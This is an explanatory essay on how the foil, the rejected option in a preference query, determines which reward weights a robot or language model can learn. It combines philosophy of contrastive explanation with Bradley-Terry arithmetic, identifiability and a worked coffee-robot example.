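# Choosing the foil when inferring human preferences from contrastive questions

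## Preference questions and the foils inside them

A contrastive question asks a person to choose one option over another, or to say why they chose it. Engineers use these questions to teach robots and language models what people want. The option the person turns down is the foil, a term from the philosophy of explanation. The choice of foil matters because the answer can only show what the person thinks of the differences between the two options.

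### Why machines learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a machine by trial and error, needs a reward function, a rule that scores every piece of behaviour so that training can favour whatever scores well. Video games already have a score, but for much of what people want from machines, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to work out the score from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule that roughly fits the task will often reward behaviour nobody wanted.

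A person can instead show the machine what to do, but only if the person can do it, which rules out tasks like finding a good gait for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. A program fitted a reward function to the answers, and the machine trained on that function while more answers came in. It learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the experiment with at most five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which seems hard to specify with a formula.

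The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the answers were just as useful for learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the slightly stronger claim that comparisons are often both easier and more reliable than scores.

Developers of language models have a similar reason. They usually begin by training a model to imitate good answers that people have written, but such answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In their running example, taken from a public dataset, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was.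 One replied "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. A single choice cannot show which of these qualities the person liked. The largest companies still collect preferences this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

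### Queries, features and weights

A household robot picking up plates from a kitchen table has to choose how far to stay from obstacles and how fast to move. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, uses this example to point out that the right behaviour often varies from one user to the next, so the robot has to ask. A *preference query* shows a person two or more options and asks which they prefer. An option is usually a trajectory in robotics (the full sequence of positions and movements from start to finish) and a piece of text for a language model.

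A *feature* is a measurable property of an option that may matter to the person, such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle. The *reward weights* are numbers that say how much each feature counts for that person. In the simplest and commonest model, the reward of an option $x$ is the weighted sum of its features:

$$R(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(x)$$

Here $\phi_1(x)$ is the value of the first feature and $w_1$ is its weight, and so on. A negative weight means that the person prefers less of that feature. The engineer knows the features and wants to find the weights from people's answers, which is called *reward inference*.

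With a robot, somebody normally has to list the features beforehand, and the robot can't learn a weight for a value missing from the list. Language models don't need a list because the network turns each prompt and answer into a long row of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 for GPT-3), and developers can fit a weighted sum to those. The arithmetic is the same as for a robot, but nobody has named the features, so it is much harder to see what two answers have in common.

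### The Bradley-Terry model

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward. They misjudge, or hesitate between two things that they like about equally. To learn from their answers an engineer needs some assumption about how often this happens, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. On this model the probability that a person chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

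The second form is useful here because it contains the two rewards only as a difference. If the difference is zero, the person picks A half the time. As A's reward rises above the other option's, the probability of picking A approaches 1, following an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

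To learn the weights, the engineer uses the formula in reverse, finding the weights that make the collected answers most probable. Liu and colleagues show that, with a weighted-sum reward, this is an ordinary logistic regression whose inputs are the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. Bıyık and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over the possible weights and update it after each answer, which also measures how much uncertainty remains.

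The model describes human psychology only roughly. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a messier process, and states that the model does not require human values to be a single number or human error to follow a logistic curve. The model is useful because it makes the calculation possible. One known defect is that it predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is large, whereas real people still occasionally press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, whatever the options.

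### Fact and foil

The term "foil" comes from philosophers who study explanation. Peter Lipton observed in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" What happened is the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*. Lipton discusses an example from fellow philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. One reason Lewis went to Monash was that he had good friends there, but this doesn't explain why he went there *rather than to Oxford*, because he had good friends in Oxford too.

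When a person chooses between options, the fact is the option they take, and each option they reject is a foil. In a question like "A or B?", neither option is the foil until the person answers. The questioner controls which options are paired, so choosing a foil for A means choosing the option to offer alongside it.

The questioner supplies the foil in an ordinary preference query. Both options are on the screen, so the person choosing and whoever analyses the answer know exactly which option the person gave up.

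Often, however, the person simply does something, and the foil is whatever they could have done instead. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed reading much of human behaviour this way. Someone who guides a robot's arm through a task has chosen that movement over all the others they might have shown, though nobody listed them. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen a halted robot over whatever the robot was about to do. Engineers can then treat behaviour as evidence about rewards even when it doesn't look like an answer to a question, but they have to guess what the alternatives were and may guess wrong. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch, although its alternatives in a demonstration are the other actions open at each step rather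 than whole movements.

A *why-question* asks for the reason behind a choice, and it refers to a foil that the questioner often leaves out. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates the resulting problem with Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton gave a good answer to a different question, why he robbed banks rather than other places. We can't infer his view of theft from this answer, because every option he was comparing was a robbery.

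*Contrastive learning* is a family of methods for training neural networks, common in work on images, and has little to do with contrastive questions about preferences. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains that its training losses pull the network's internal representations of similar items together and push those of dissimilar items apart. The network trains on these pairs as examples, and nobody has to prefer one item to the other.

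### A robot that carries coffee

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Their features include the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays, which they measure by how closely the arm's vertical axis lines up with true vertical. In their user study, twelve people each answered ten questions per task about which of two trajectories was better. They watched the trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe.

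A much simpler coffee robot can show how foils work. Each of its five routes has three features, scored 1 or 0: whether the route is quick, stays clear of the person, and keeps the cup upright. The person it works for gives a weight of 1 to being quick, 2 to staying clear of the person, and 3 to keeping the cup upright. The robot has to learn these weights by asking.

| Route | Quick (weight 1) | Clear of the person (weight 2) | Cup upright (weight 3) | Reward |
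|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Route A is slow but has no other faults. B saves time by passing too close to the person. C is quick and keeps its distance but tips the coffee cup. D is quick but passes too close and tips the cup. E is slow and passes too close but doesn't tip the cup.

Suppose the robot offers A together with one of the others. Against B, the difference in reward is 5 − 4 = 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 0.73 chance that the person chooses A. Against C, the difference is 2 and the chance is 0.88. Against D, the difference is 4 and the chance is 0.98. If we include the one-in-ten chance of answering by coin toss that Christiano and colleagues added, the last figure falls to 0.93. C and E have the same reward, so a person choosing between them would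 pick each equally often.

These figures depend on the size of the weights as well as their proportions. Doubling all three weights would raise the chance of choosing A over B from 0.73 to 0.88, so larger weights describe someone who answers more consistently. Many researchers, including Jeon and colleagues, represent consistency with a separate number, β, and multiply the rewards by it. In the coffee example, β is 1.

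Subtracting the features of B from those of A gives the *feature difference*, which here is (−1, 1, 0): A scores lower on speed, higher on distance from the person, and the same on the cup. Suppose the robot does not know the weight $c$ that the person gives the cup. The reward of A is then $2 + c$ and the reward of B is $1 + c$, so the difference is 1 whatever the value of $c$, and the person would choose A 73% of the time whether or not they mind a spill. Asking "A or B?" a thousand times would give the robot a good estimate of how distance weighs against speed, but no information about $c$.

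Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot that can go over a rug or around it. A person's choice between the two paths shows what they think of the robot crossing the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal, because both paths end there. If the two options are identical, the robot learns nothing.

To learn about the cup, the robot could offer C instead of B. The feature difference becomes (−1, 0, 1), so the weight of the cup now affects the answer, but the weight of distance from the person no longer does. If the robot offers D, all three features differ, and the feature difference is (−1, 1, 1). The weights of distance and the cup then affect the answer only through their sum, and the person will almost always choose A, so the robot could have guessed the answer without asking. The person, their values and route A are the same in each case, so the remaining question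 is which foil to offer.

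## What theories of contrastive explanation say about the foil

Until about 1980, most philosophers thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from laws of nature and earlier circumstances. That account doesn't use a foil, because the derivation is the same whatever alternative the asker had in mind. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* recounts that in the early 1980s Alan Garfinkel and Bas van Fraassen independently proposed that explaining means choosing from a set of alternatives. Their proposal covers people's choices as well as physical events, and several of the best-known examples in this literature are choices.

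### Garfinkel and the bank robber

The story of Willie Sutton entered philosophy through Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981). In Garfinkel's version, a priest who hopes to reform Sutton asks him why he robs banks. In other versions a journalist asks, and the exchange probably never happened. Garfinkel called the alternatives that each man has in mind a "contrast space", and Sutton's contains only robberies.

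Sutton therefore assumes in his answer that he will rob something. People make similar assumptions when they answer preference queries. A person who chooses between two routes for a coffee robot assumes that the robot will bring coffee, but might have preferred it to stay in the kitchen.

Garfinkel also described a foil as a "limited negation", a phrase that Lipton took up. "Sutton does not rob banks" would be true if he robbed trains, became a monk or died young. Naming a foil picks out just one of these possibilities.

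### Van Fraassen's three-part question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, analyzed what such a question contains, and credited the main observation to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson from 1974. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "apple" may want to know why Adam ate that rather than some other fruit, and "because he was hungry" is a bad answer. The same answer is good for someone who stresses "ate", who may want to know why Adam didn't just give the apple back to Eve.

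In van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question has a *topic*, a *contrast class* and a *relevance relation*. The topic is the statement to explain, here that Adam ate the apple. The contrast class is the set of alternatives, which speakers usually leave out because the context makes it obvious. When the question is about a choice, the contrast class is normally the *choice set*, all the options the person was choosing among, whether or not anyone listed them. The relevance relation determines what kind of answer the asker wants.

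Van Fraassen uses an example to show why the relevance relation is needed. A father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally he wants an answer like "because we are expecting company", but if the two of them are rewiring the house, he wants to hear about the switch and the current. The alternative is a dark porch in both cases, so the son can't tell from the contrast class alone which kind of answer to give. Engineers who collect preferences also have a relevance relation in mind. They want answers that reveal a person's values, and "because it was the option on the left" doesn't do that, even if it is the true cause of the choice.

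Whether a why-question has an answer can depend on the contrast class, as an example about paresis shows. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop it. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the same question comes up just after somebody has mentioned that everyone in the son's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, it has no answer. The comparison is now with the other club members, and syphilis doesn't set him apart from them.

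Hansson suggested that an answer favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class if, given the answer, the topic is more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. Van Fraassen replied that "he took vitamin C" would then explain why somebody got over a cold rather than staying ill, even if vitamin C does nothing for colds, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's own account puts no limits on the relevance relation, so with a suitably odd relation any truth could explain any other.

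### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton avoided both problems by requiring the answer to be a cause that made a difference. He took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding causes by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a case where it does not. If the two cases differ in only one possible cause, and it is present where the effect occurs, then it is a cause.

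Lipton noticed that good answers to contrastive questions have much the same structure. In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), he described it as the *Difference Condition*: to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P, and the situation in which Q failed to happen must lack a corresponding event.

Suppose Smith has paresis, but Jones and Doe do not. Smith and Doe both had untreated syphilis; Jones never had it. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis, because it helped cause his illness and nothing corresponds to it in Jones's history. It does not explain why Smith rather than Doe contracted paresis, because Doe had syphilis too. The vitamin C answer also fails, because the pill had no effect and so did not cause any recovery.

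These foils are *compatible* with the fact, since all three men could have fallen ill. The options in a preference query are usually incompatible, because the robot can take only one route. Lipton's Difference Condition covers many incompatible cases too. David Lewis had proposed a different test, in which we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lipton applied this test to Lewis's own move to Monash University. Suppose both Monash and Oxford had invited him. The Monash invitation passes Lewis's test because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it doesn't explain why he preferred Monash. It fails the Difference Condition because Oxford's invitation corresponds to Monash's.

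Lipton admitted that he had no general definition of "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to his choice between Monash and Oxford. If a robot has a list of features, the list determines what corresponds, because it pairs the speed of one route with the speed of the other. Two answers written by a language model have no such list, so it may be unclear whether a joke in one corresponds to anything in the other.

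According to Lipton, comparing Smith with Jones helps explain Smith's case because Jones stands in for Smith as he would have been without the disease, which nobody can observe. Smith could have escaped paresis in many ways, so the question "What would have been different?" is too vague to answer. Using Jones as the foil makes it more definite, since whatever the two men have in common stays fixed and only their differences can explain the outcome. Lipton points out that this works even for similarities that nobody has noticed. Likewise, an engineer who offers two texts that differ in a single sentence keeps their tone the same without having to define tone.

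### Whether the foil can be dropped

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?" On this view, the foil just adds not-Q to the facts we have to explain. When P and Q exclude each other, we can simply explain P and then observe that P ruled out Q.

Lipton replies that the recipe fails with compatible foils, because Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. With incompatible foils, he argues, the recipe falsely implies that any explanation of P works equally well for every foil. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well, the altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

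An example in Lipton's 1991 book is closer to the problem of learning preferences. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* one evening. It does not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it leaves open why he went out. A full explanation of "*Jumpers* and not *Candide*" would have to include that reason, so answering the contrastive question takes less than explaining the conjunction. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, also rejects reducing the contrastive question to the conjunction, and holds that no statement without a contrast can replace the contrastive one.

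Lewis thought that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that a foil indicates which part of that history the asker wants. On this view, a foil helps people communicate but does not create a new kind of thing to explain. The dispute is still open, but someone trying to learn a person's values does not need to settle it. If Lewis is right, the complete causal history of choosing *Jumpers* includes the person's reasons for going out, but the question about *Candide* still brings out only the part about plays.

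### Contrasts without a second case

The other main objection is that some good contrastive explanations do not cite a difference of Lipton's kind. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, and a particle swerved rather than moving straight because it passed through a field. Each example involves only one object, so there is no second case from which a corresponding event could be missing. Lipton raised both examples himself and conceded that his model was too simple. He suggested adding a counterfactual, which in the thermometer example is that the temperature would not have risen if the mercury had fallen.

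Ylikoski makes the counterfactual central to contrastive explanation. He requires the fact and the foil to be mutually exclusive, which rules out the Smith and Jones example but fits a choice between two routes. He explains actions counterfactually too, saying that the agent's beliefs and desires led to the choice through deliberation and that the agent would have acted differently with different beliefs or desires.

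Explaining choices seems to require both accounts. The invitations to Monash and Oxford fit Lipton's condition, because each university either did or didn't send one. A person's desire for good company is more like the temperature, because it isn't present at one university and missing at the other. We can only ask whether the choice would have changed if the desire had been weaker. Lewis had good friends in both places, so a weaker desire would have made both options less attractive and left his preference between them about the same. A desire makes a difference to a choice when the options differ in how well they satisfy it.

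### Reasons for one option rather than another

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in "A Contrastivist Manifesto" (2008), and Justin Snedegar, in *Contrastive Reasons* (2017), make a similar claim about reasons for action. They argue that a fact is a reason for an option only relative to alternatives, whereas on the usual view it simply is or isn't a reason. For example, a restaurant's low prices are a reason to eat there rather than at the expensive place next door, but not a reason to eat there rather than at the equally cheap place across the street.

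In Snedegar's account, roughly, a fact is a reason for one option over others when it explains why that option serves some objective better than they do. The objective here would be saving money. An obvious alternative is that low prices are a reason for eating at either of the cheap restaurants, and the two reasons cancel out. "A reason for this rather than that" would then only mean that one option has stronger reasons in its favor. Snedegar argues that such translations do not work for every case.

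Both sides would agree that a learner can't infer how much a person cares about money from a choice between two equally cheap restaurants. They disagree about how the learner can use the answers it gets. Reward weights are non-contrastive, in that the coffee robot learns one number for keeping the cup upright and uses it for every pair of routes. A weight learned from one pair might be wrong for the next if a fact could be a strong reason against one foil and a weak reason against another, even when the feature differs by the same amount. Snedegar's version limits this risk, because the objectives stay the same when the alternatives change. Whether people's objectives are that stable is a question for psychology, and their choices do sometimes depend on which other options are available.

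### Miller's case for using this work in AI

The philosophers' work reached computer science mainly through a survey, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which examined more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller wrote it to help researchers who build systems that explain their own decisions. He argued that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what an outsider will find helpful.

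Miller drew four findings from the survey. People ask for explanations relative to a foil. They expect one or two selected causes, not all of them. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things as part of a conversation, in light of what they think the other person believes. He considered contrast one of the most important findings for AI because it changes what a system has to compute. Take a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. To explain fully why it labelled a picture "beetle", it would have to mention legs, eyes, wings and more. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", it can just say that the animal has six legs. (This would not help somebody who had expected "fly", since flies have six legs too.)

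He also gives an example of a desire that fails to explain a choice. Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This is a good explanation if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

Researchers in the survey disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact because they are curious how it fits into the world, and then want the whole chain of causes. They think contrastive questions typically come from surprise. Miller sides with the majority, who think that even a bare "Why?" has an implicit foil. The disagreement hardly matters for someone designing preference queries, because a query always has at least two options.

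### An experiment with predicted foils

If an explanation should address the alternative a person has in mind, a machine has to identify that alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried predicting it in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They gave people descriptions of fictional characters and asked which of seven exercises would suit each one best. For example, the AI suggested pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old who does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

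The researchers chose as the foil the exercise that laypeople were most likely to pick, leaving out the one the AI suggested. To predict people's choices, they collected laypeople's unaided answers and represented each exercise by how well it matched the character's fitness, goals and preferences. They then subtracted the features of one exercise from those of another and trained a linear classifier to predict which one people would pick. Engineers use essentially the same method to infer reward weights, although here the weights describe people's beliefs about exercise rather than what they want for themselves. For Natalie, the foil was resistance training. The explanation included only that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates was better for flexibility.

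The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each person did five tasks alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers measured *learning* as the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five. The AI was right on about 71% of the tasks, while people in earlier trials got about 30% right without help.

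| Help during the fourteen middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI suggestion with all the reasons for it | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the person's own answer, after they gave it | 43% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the predicted answer | 47% |

People learned more from the predicted foil than from the ordinary list of reasons, by eight percentage points (p = 0.02), a fairly small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They did about equally well during the assisted tasks (56% correct against 58%), so the extra learning did not come with worse decisions. The comparison with the group that had no help is less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored close to chance from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it.

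The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker. The predicted foil's lead over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because even a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so it was still a plausible alternative. Using the person's own answer as the foil did no better than using the predicted one, and not significantly better than the ordinary list of reasons, even though it should be the ideal foil because nothing has to be predicted. However, that group saw the explanation only after answering, and saw no contrast if their answer matched the AI's.

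Predicted foils did not make people more sceptical either. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, the same rate as with ordinary explanations. The foil was also wrong in those cases, so comparing the two options could not lead anyone to the right answer.

### From explaining choices to learning from them

In this experiment the machine explained and the person learned, whereas in a preference query the machine learns from the person's choice. One could argue that the philosophers' conclusions also apply to preference queries, starting from the premise that explanations cite differences. This premise looks sound for choices, provided that "difference" includes Ylikoski's counterfactual kind. Someone explaining why they took route A rather than route B will mention something that favoured A, and "it kept the cup upright" doesn't explain the choice if B kept it upright too.

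The next premise, that people's choices depend on the differences between the options, is a claim about how people decide and doesn't follow from anything about explanation. The Bradley-Terry model with a weighted-sum reward assumes it, but people do not always decide this way. For example, if both routes tip the cup, hot coffee may spill, and the person may care more than usual about the robot keeping its distance. The tipping then affects the choice even though it is the same on both routes.

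By elementary probability, an answer is evidence about a value only if that value affects how likely the answer was. This is why the coffee robot learned nothing about spills from the choice between routes A and B. Together with the premise that choices respond to differences between the options, this principle implies that an answer is evidence only about the values that bear on those differences.

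This conclusion does not depend on the premise about explanations. That premise matters when the person also gives a reason, and it then leads to a similar limit. A person asked "Why A rather than B?" after the choice is unlikely to mention the cup, because the cup did not make the difference.

The analogy between explaining and learning also fails because an explainer already knows the causes and only has to pick among them. For instance, route A stays farther from the person than route D and is better at keeping the cup upright. The person knows which of these advantages matters more to them and can say so, but a robot that sees only the choice of A over D can't tell how much each one mattered. Lipton said he had not settled how to treat cases with several differences. They complicate explanation, but the explainer can mention whichever difference matters most. A learner faces such cases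 with almost every pair. The learner is more like Mill's experimenter, who wants two cases that are alike in every possible cause but one.

Chance also affects explanation and learning differently. A person with the weights in the coffee example picks B over A about 27% of the time. Ylikoski defends the principle that if something explains one outcome, it cannot also explain an incompatible outcome in a similar case. By that standard, the weights do not fully explain either answer, since the same weights produce both. A robot learning the weights does not need to explain single answers. It can infer how far apart the two rewards are from the split between 73% and 27% over many answers. If the person always chose A, the robot would learn only that A was better.

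Finally, the foil a person would ask about may not be the one a learner needs. Miller notes that people usually ask "why" when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected. People also ask when they want to fix something. In Lipton's example, a driver asks why a car is belching black smoke rather than running normally, because the driver wants it to run normally. A visitor who sees the coffee robot take the slow route A might ask why its owner doesn't prefer the faster route B. If the robot already knows how its owner weighs speed against distance, it learns nothing from the answer. It would learn more by offering route C, which tips the cup, as the foil, even though no visitor would think to ask about it.

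## What a foil makes learnable

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, simple algebra shows what the coffee robot gains by offering route C instead of route B, and why it may never learn some values no matter how many questions it asks.

### Shared features cancel

On the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In terms of the weights, that difference is

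$$R(A)-R(B)=w_1[\phi_1(A)-\phi_1(B)]+\dots+w_k[\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)]=w\cdot\Delta$$

Here Δ is the feature difference, and the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of Δ and adding up the results. If both options have the same value for a feature, its entry is 0, so its weight adds nothing to the sum, however large it is. Lipton's Difference Condition limits explanations similarly, but for a weighted-sum reward the limit follows from the arithmetic.

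Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot\Delta$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is 1 when the person picks A 73% of the time, 2 at 88%, and 4 at 98%. A robot that knows how often the person picks A over B therefore has one equation about the weights.

A feature that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels, even if nobody has listed it. People who rate language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so anything the prompt alone adds to the reward cancels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that no comparison during training can therefore detect a change that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. A model can learn which of two poems is better without learning whether either is better than a good answer to a tax question. *ResponseRank*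 (2025) adds that learned scores are only comparable between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

### Counting directions

A weight is *identifiable* if unlimited answers to the questions asked would determine its value. Suppose the robot asks every question it can form from routes A, B and C.

| Question | Feature difference | What the answers depend on | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
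| A or B | (−1, 1, 0) | distance weight − speed weight | 1 |
| A or C | (−1, 0, 1) | cup weight − speed weight | 2 |
| B or C | (0, −1, 1) | cup weight − distance weight | 1 |

The robot could have worked out the last row by subtracting the first from the second. The three feature differences therefore span only two dimensions, but there are three weights to find.

The robot cannot detect a change that adds the same number to all three weights. Each of these routes has two of the three good features, so adding 10 to every weight adds 20 to every reward and leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. The true weights are (1, 2, 3), but (11, 12, 13) and (−2, −1, 0) would produce the same answers at the same rates. Someone with the last set would prefer the robot to be slow and pass close by, and would not care about the cup. None of the three weights is identifiable, although the differences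 between them are.

Route D fixes this. The feature difference between A and D is (−1, 1, 1). No combination of the other three differences can produce it, because their entries always add up to 0 and its entries add up to 1. The log-odds of choosing A over D are 4, and those of choosing A over B are 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives the weight of the cup, 3, and the other two weights follow from the table. D supplies the missing direction even though it looked like a useless foil when the robot considered it alone, since the person nearly always rejects it.

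In general, finding $k$ weights takes at least $k$ questions with linearly independent feature differences. For a language model with 4,096 features, that means at least 4,096 suitable pairs, and the available pairs may still not cover every direction. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* therefore restricts its analysis to the directions that the chosen pairs span.

### What an answer says about the weights

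Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake. Choosing A over B then shows only that distance matters at least as much as speed. If each possible set of weights is a point in space, this answer rules out the half that lies on one side of a flat surface. Then choosing A over C leaves a third of the original space, and choosing B over C leaves a sixth. The robot now knows how the three weights rank, but someone with weights of (1, 2, 300) would have given the same three answers. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because a person who makes no mistakes will give the same answers again.

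Real people are inconsistent, so the rate at which they choose A also measures the size of the gap relative to their inconsistency. Weights of (10, 20, 30) with a consistency β of 0.1 predict the same answers as weights of (1, 2, 3) with a β of 1. If β is unknown, the robot can learn only the ratios between the weights.

Ratios are enough for choosing a route, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which route is best. They cause problems when an engineer pools answers from several people, because a careful person seems to have stronger preferences than a careless one. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each person a separate β, but note that even this may be too simple, as the same person can be reliable on some prompts but not others.

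The problem gets worse if the noise varies between options. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and its own spread, and proves that pairwise choices cannot determine both. It therefore collects two more labels for each response, which need no foil and record whether the response meets each of two fixed standards. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that comparisons can reveal an unknown scale, provided that each comparison has a margin of known size built into its score and the margins around at least one loop of responses do not cancel. The reward differences around a loop from A to B to C and back to A always sum to zero, so any remainder comes from the margins, and its size gives the scale.

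*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains the most pessimistic result of this kind. It assumes that people may give each pair a different amount of attention and may lean towards one option by default, for reasons unrelated to reward. Any set of rewards can then explain any set of answers. For example, if B is better than A by 5 points but the person has a default lean of 6 points towards A, they would still choose A 73% of the time. More answers, a larger network or a Bayesian prior would not determine which rewards are correct.

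This result depends on giving every pair its own adjustable default, which allows a lot of freedom, and it isn't evidence that people behave that way. But it does show that using one β for every pair and no defaults is a strong assumption, which the answers alone can't confirm.

### How much each question adds

Two questions can depend on the same weights and still differ greatly in how fast they reveal them. The standard measure is the *Fisher information matrix*. Liu and colleagues give its form for one preference query:

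$$I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The product $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ is a square table whose entries are the entries of Δ multiplied together in pairs. For the question "A or B?", $p$ is 0.731, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.197 and the matrix is

$$0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The last row and column belong to the cup, and they contain only zeros, because this question says nothing about it.

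The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the person is equally likely to choose either option, and it shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes predictable. For "A or D?" it is only 0.018. Information adds up across separate answers, and more information means a smaller error. A hundred answers to "A or B?" would give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.23, while a hundred answers to "A or D?" would give a standard error of 0.75. D therefore makes the cup's weight identifiable, but the robot would need about eleven times as many answers to bring the error down to 0.23.

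Asking "C or E?" would complete the set just as "A or D?" does, but with 14 times as much information per answer. The feature difference between routes C and E, (1, 1, −1), also lies outside the two directions that A, B and C span, and the person picks each route half the time because they have the same reward. Liu and colleagues observe that a comparison is informative when the features differ a lot and the answer is still uncertain. Those two requirements usually conflict, since options that differ a lot tend to have very different rewards. C and E satisfy both because C's advantages in speed and distance exactly offset its spilled coffee.

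However, $p$ depends on the weights the robot is trying to find, so rules that select questions by how informative they are have to work from a current guess of the weights and revise it.

### When features interact

A *minimal pair* is two options that differ in only one feature. It seems ideal for learning that feature's weight, because no other feature can explain the answer. Routes A and E differ only in their distance from the person, and so do C and D. With a weighted-sum reward, the two pairs are interchangeable, and the person would choose the more distant route 88% of the time in each.

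But a person might well mind a close pass more when the robot is also tipping a cup of hot coffee. Suppose a route that does both loses two extra points. Only D does both, so its reward falls from 1 to −1. The person still chooses A over E 88% of the time, but now chooses C over D 98% of the time. A robot that asked only about A and E would conclude that the weight of distance is 2, and one that asked only about C and D would conclude that it is 4. Each estimate would be right only for the kind of route that robot had asked about.

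The position of the cup is the same within each pair, but it cancels only if it adds a fixed amount to the reward. When features interact, a shared feature affects how much the difference between the options matters.

Asking about both pairs shows that something interacts with distance, but not what it is. The cup is upright in A and E and tipped in C and D, but A and E are also slow while C and D are quick, so speed could be responsible. To tell whether the cup or speed is responsible, the robot would need to compare B with another route, such as a quick one with no faults.

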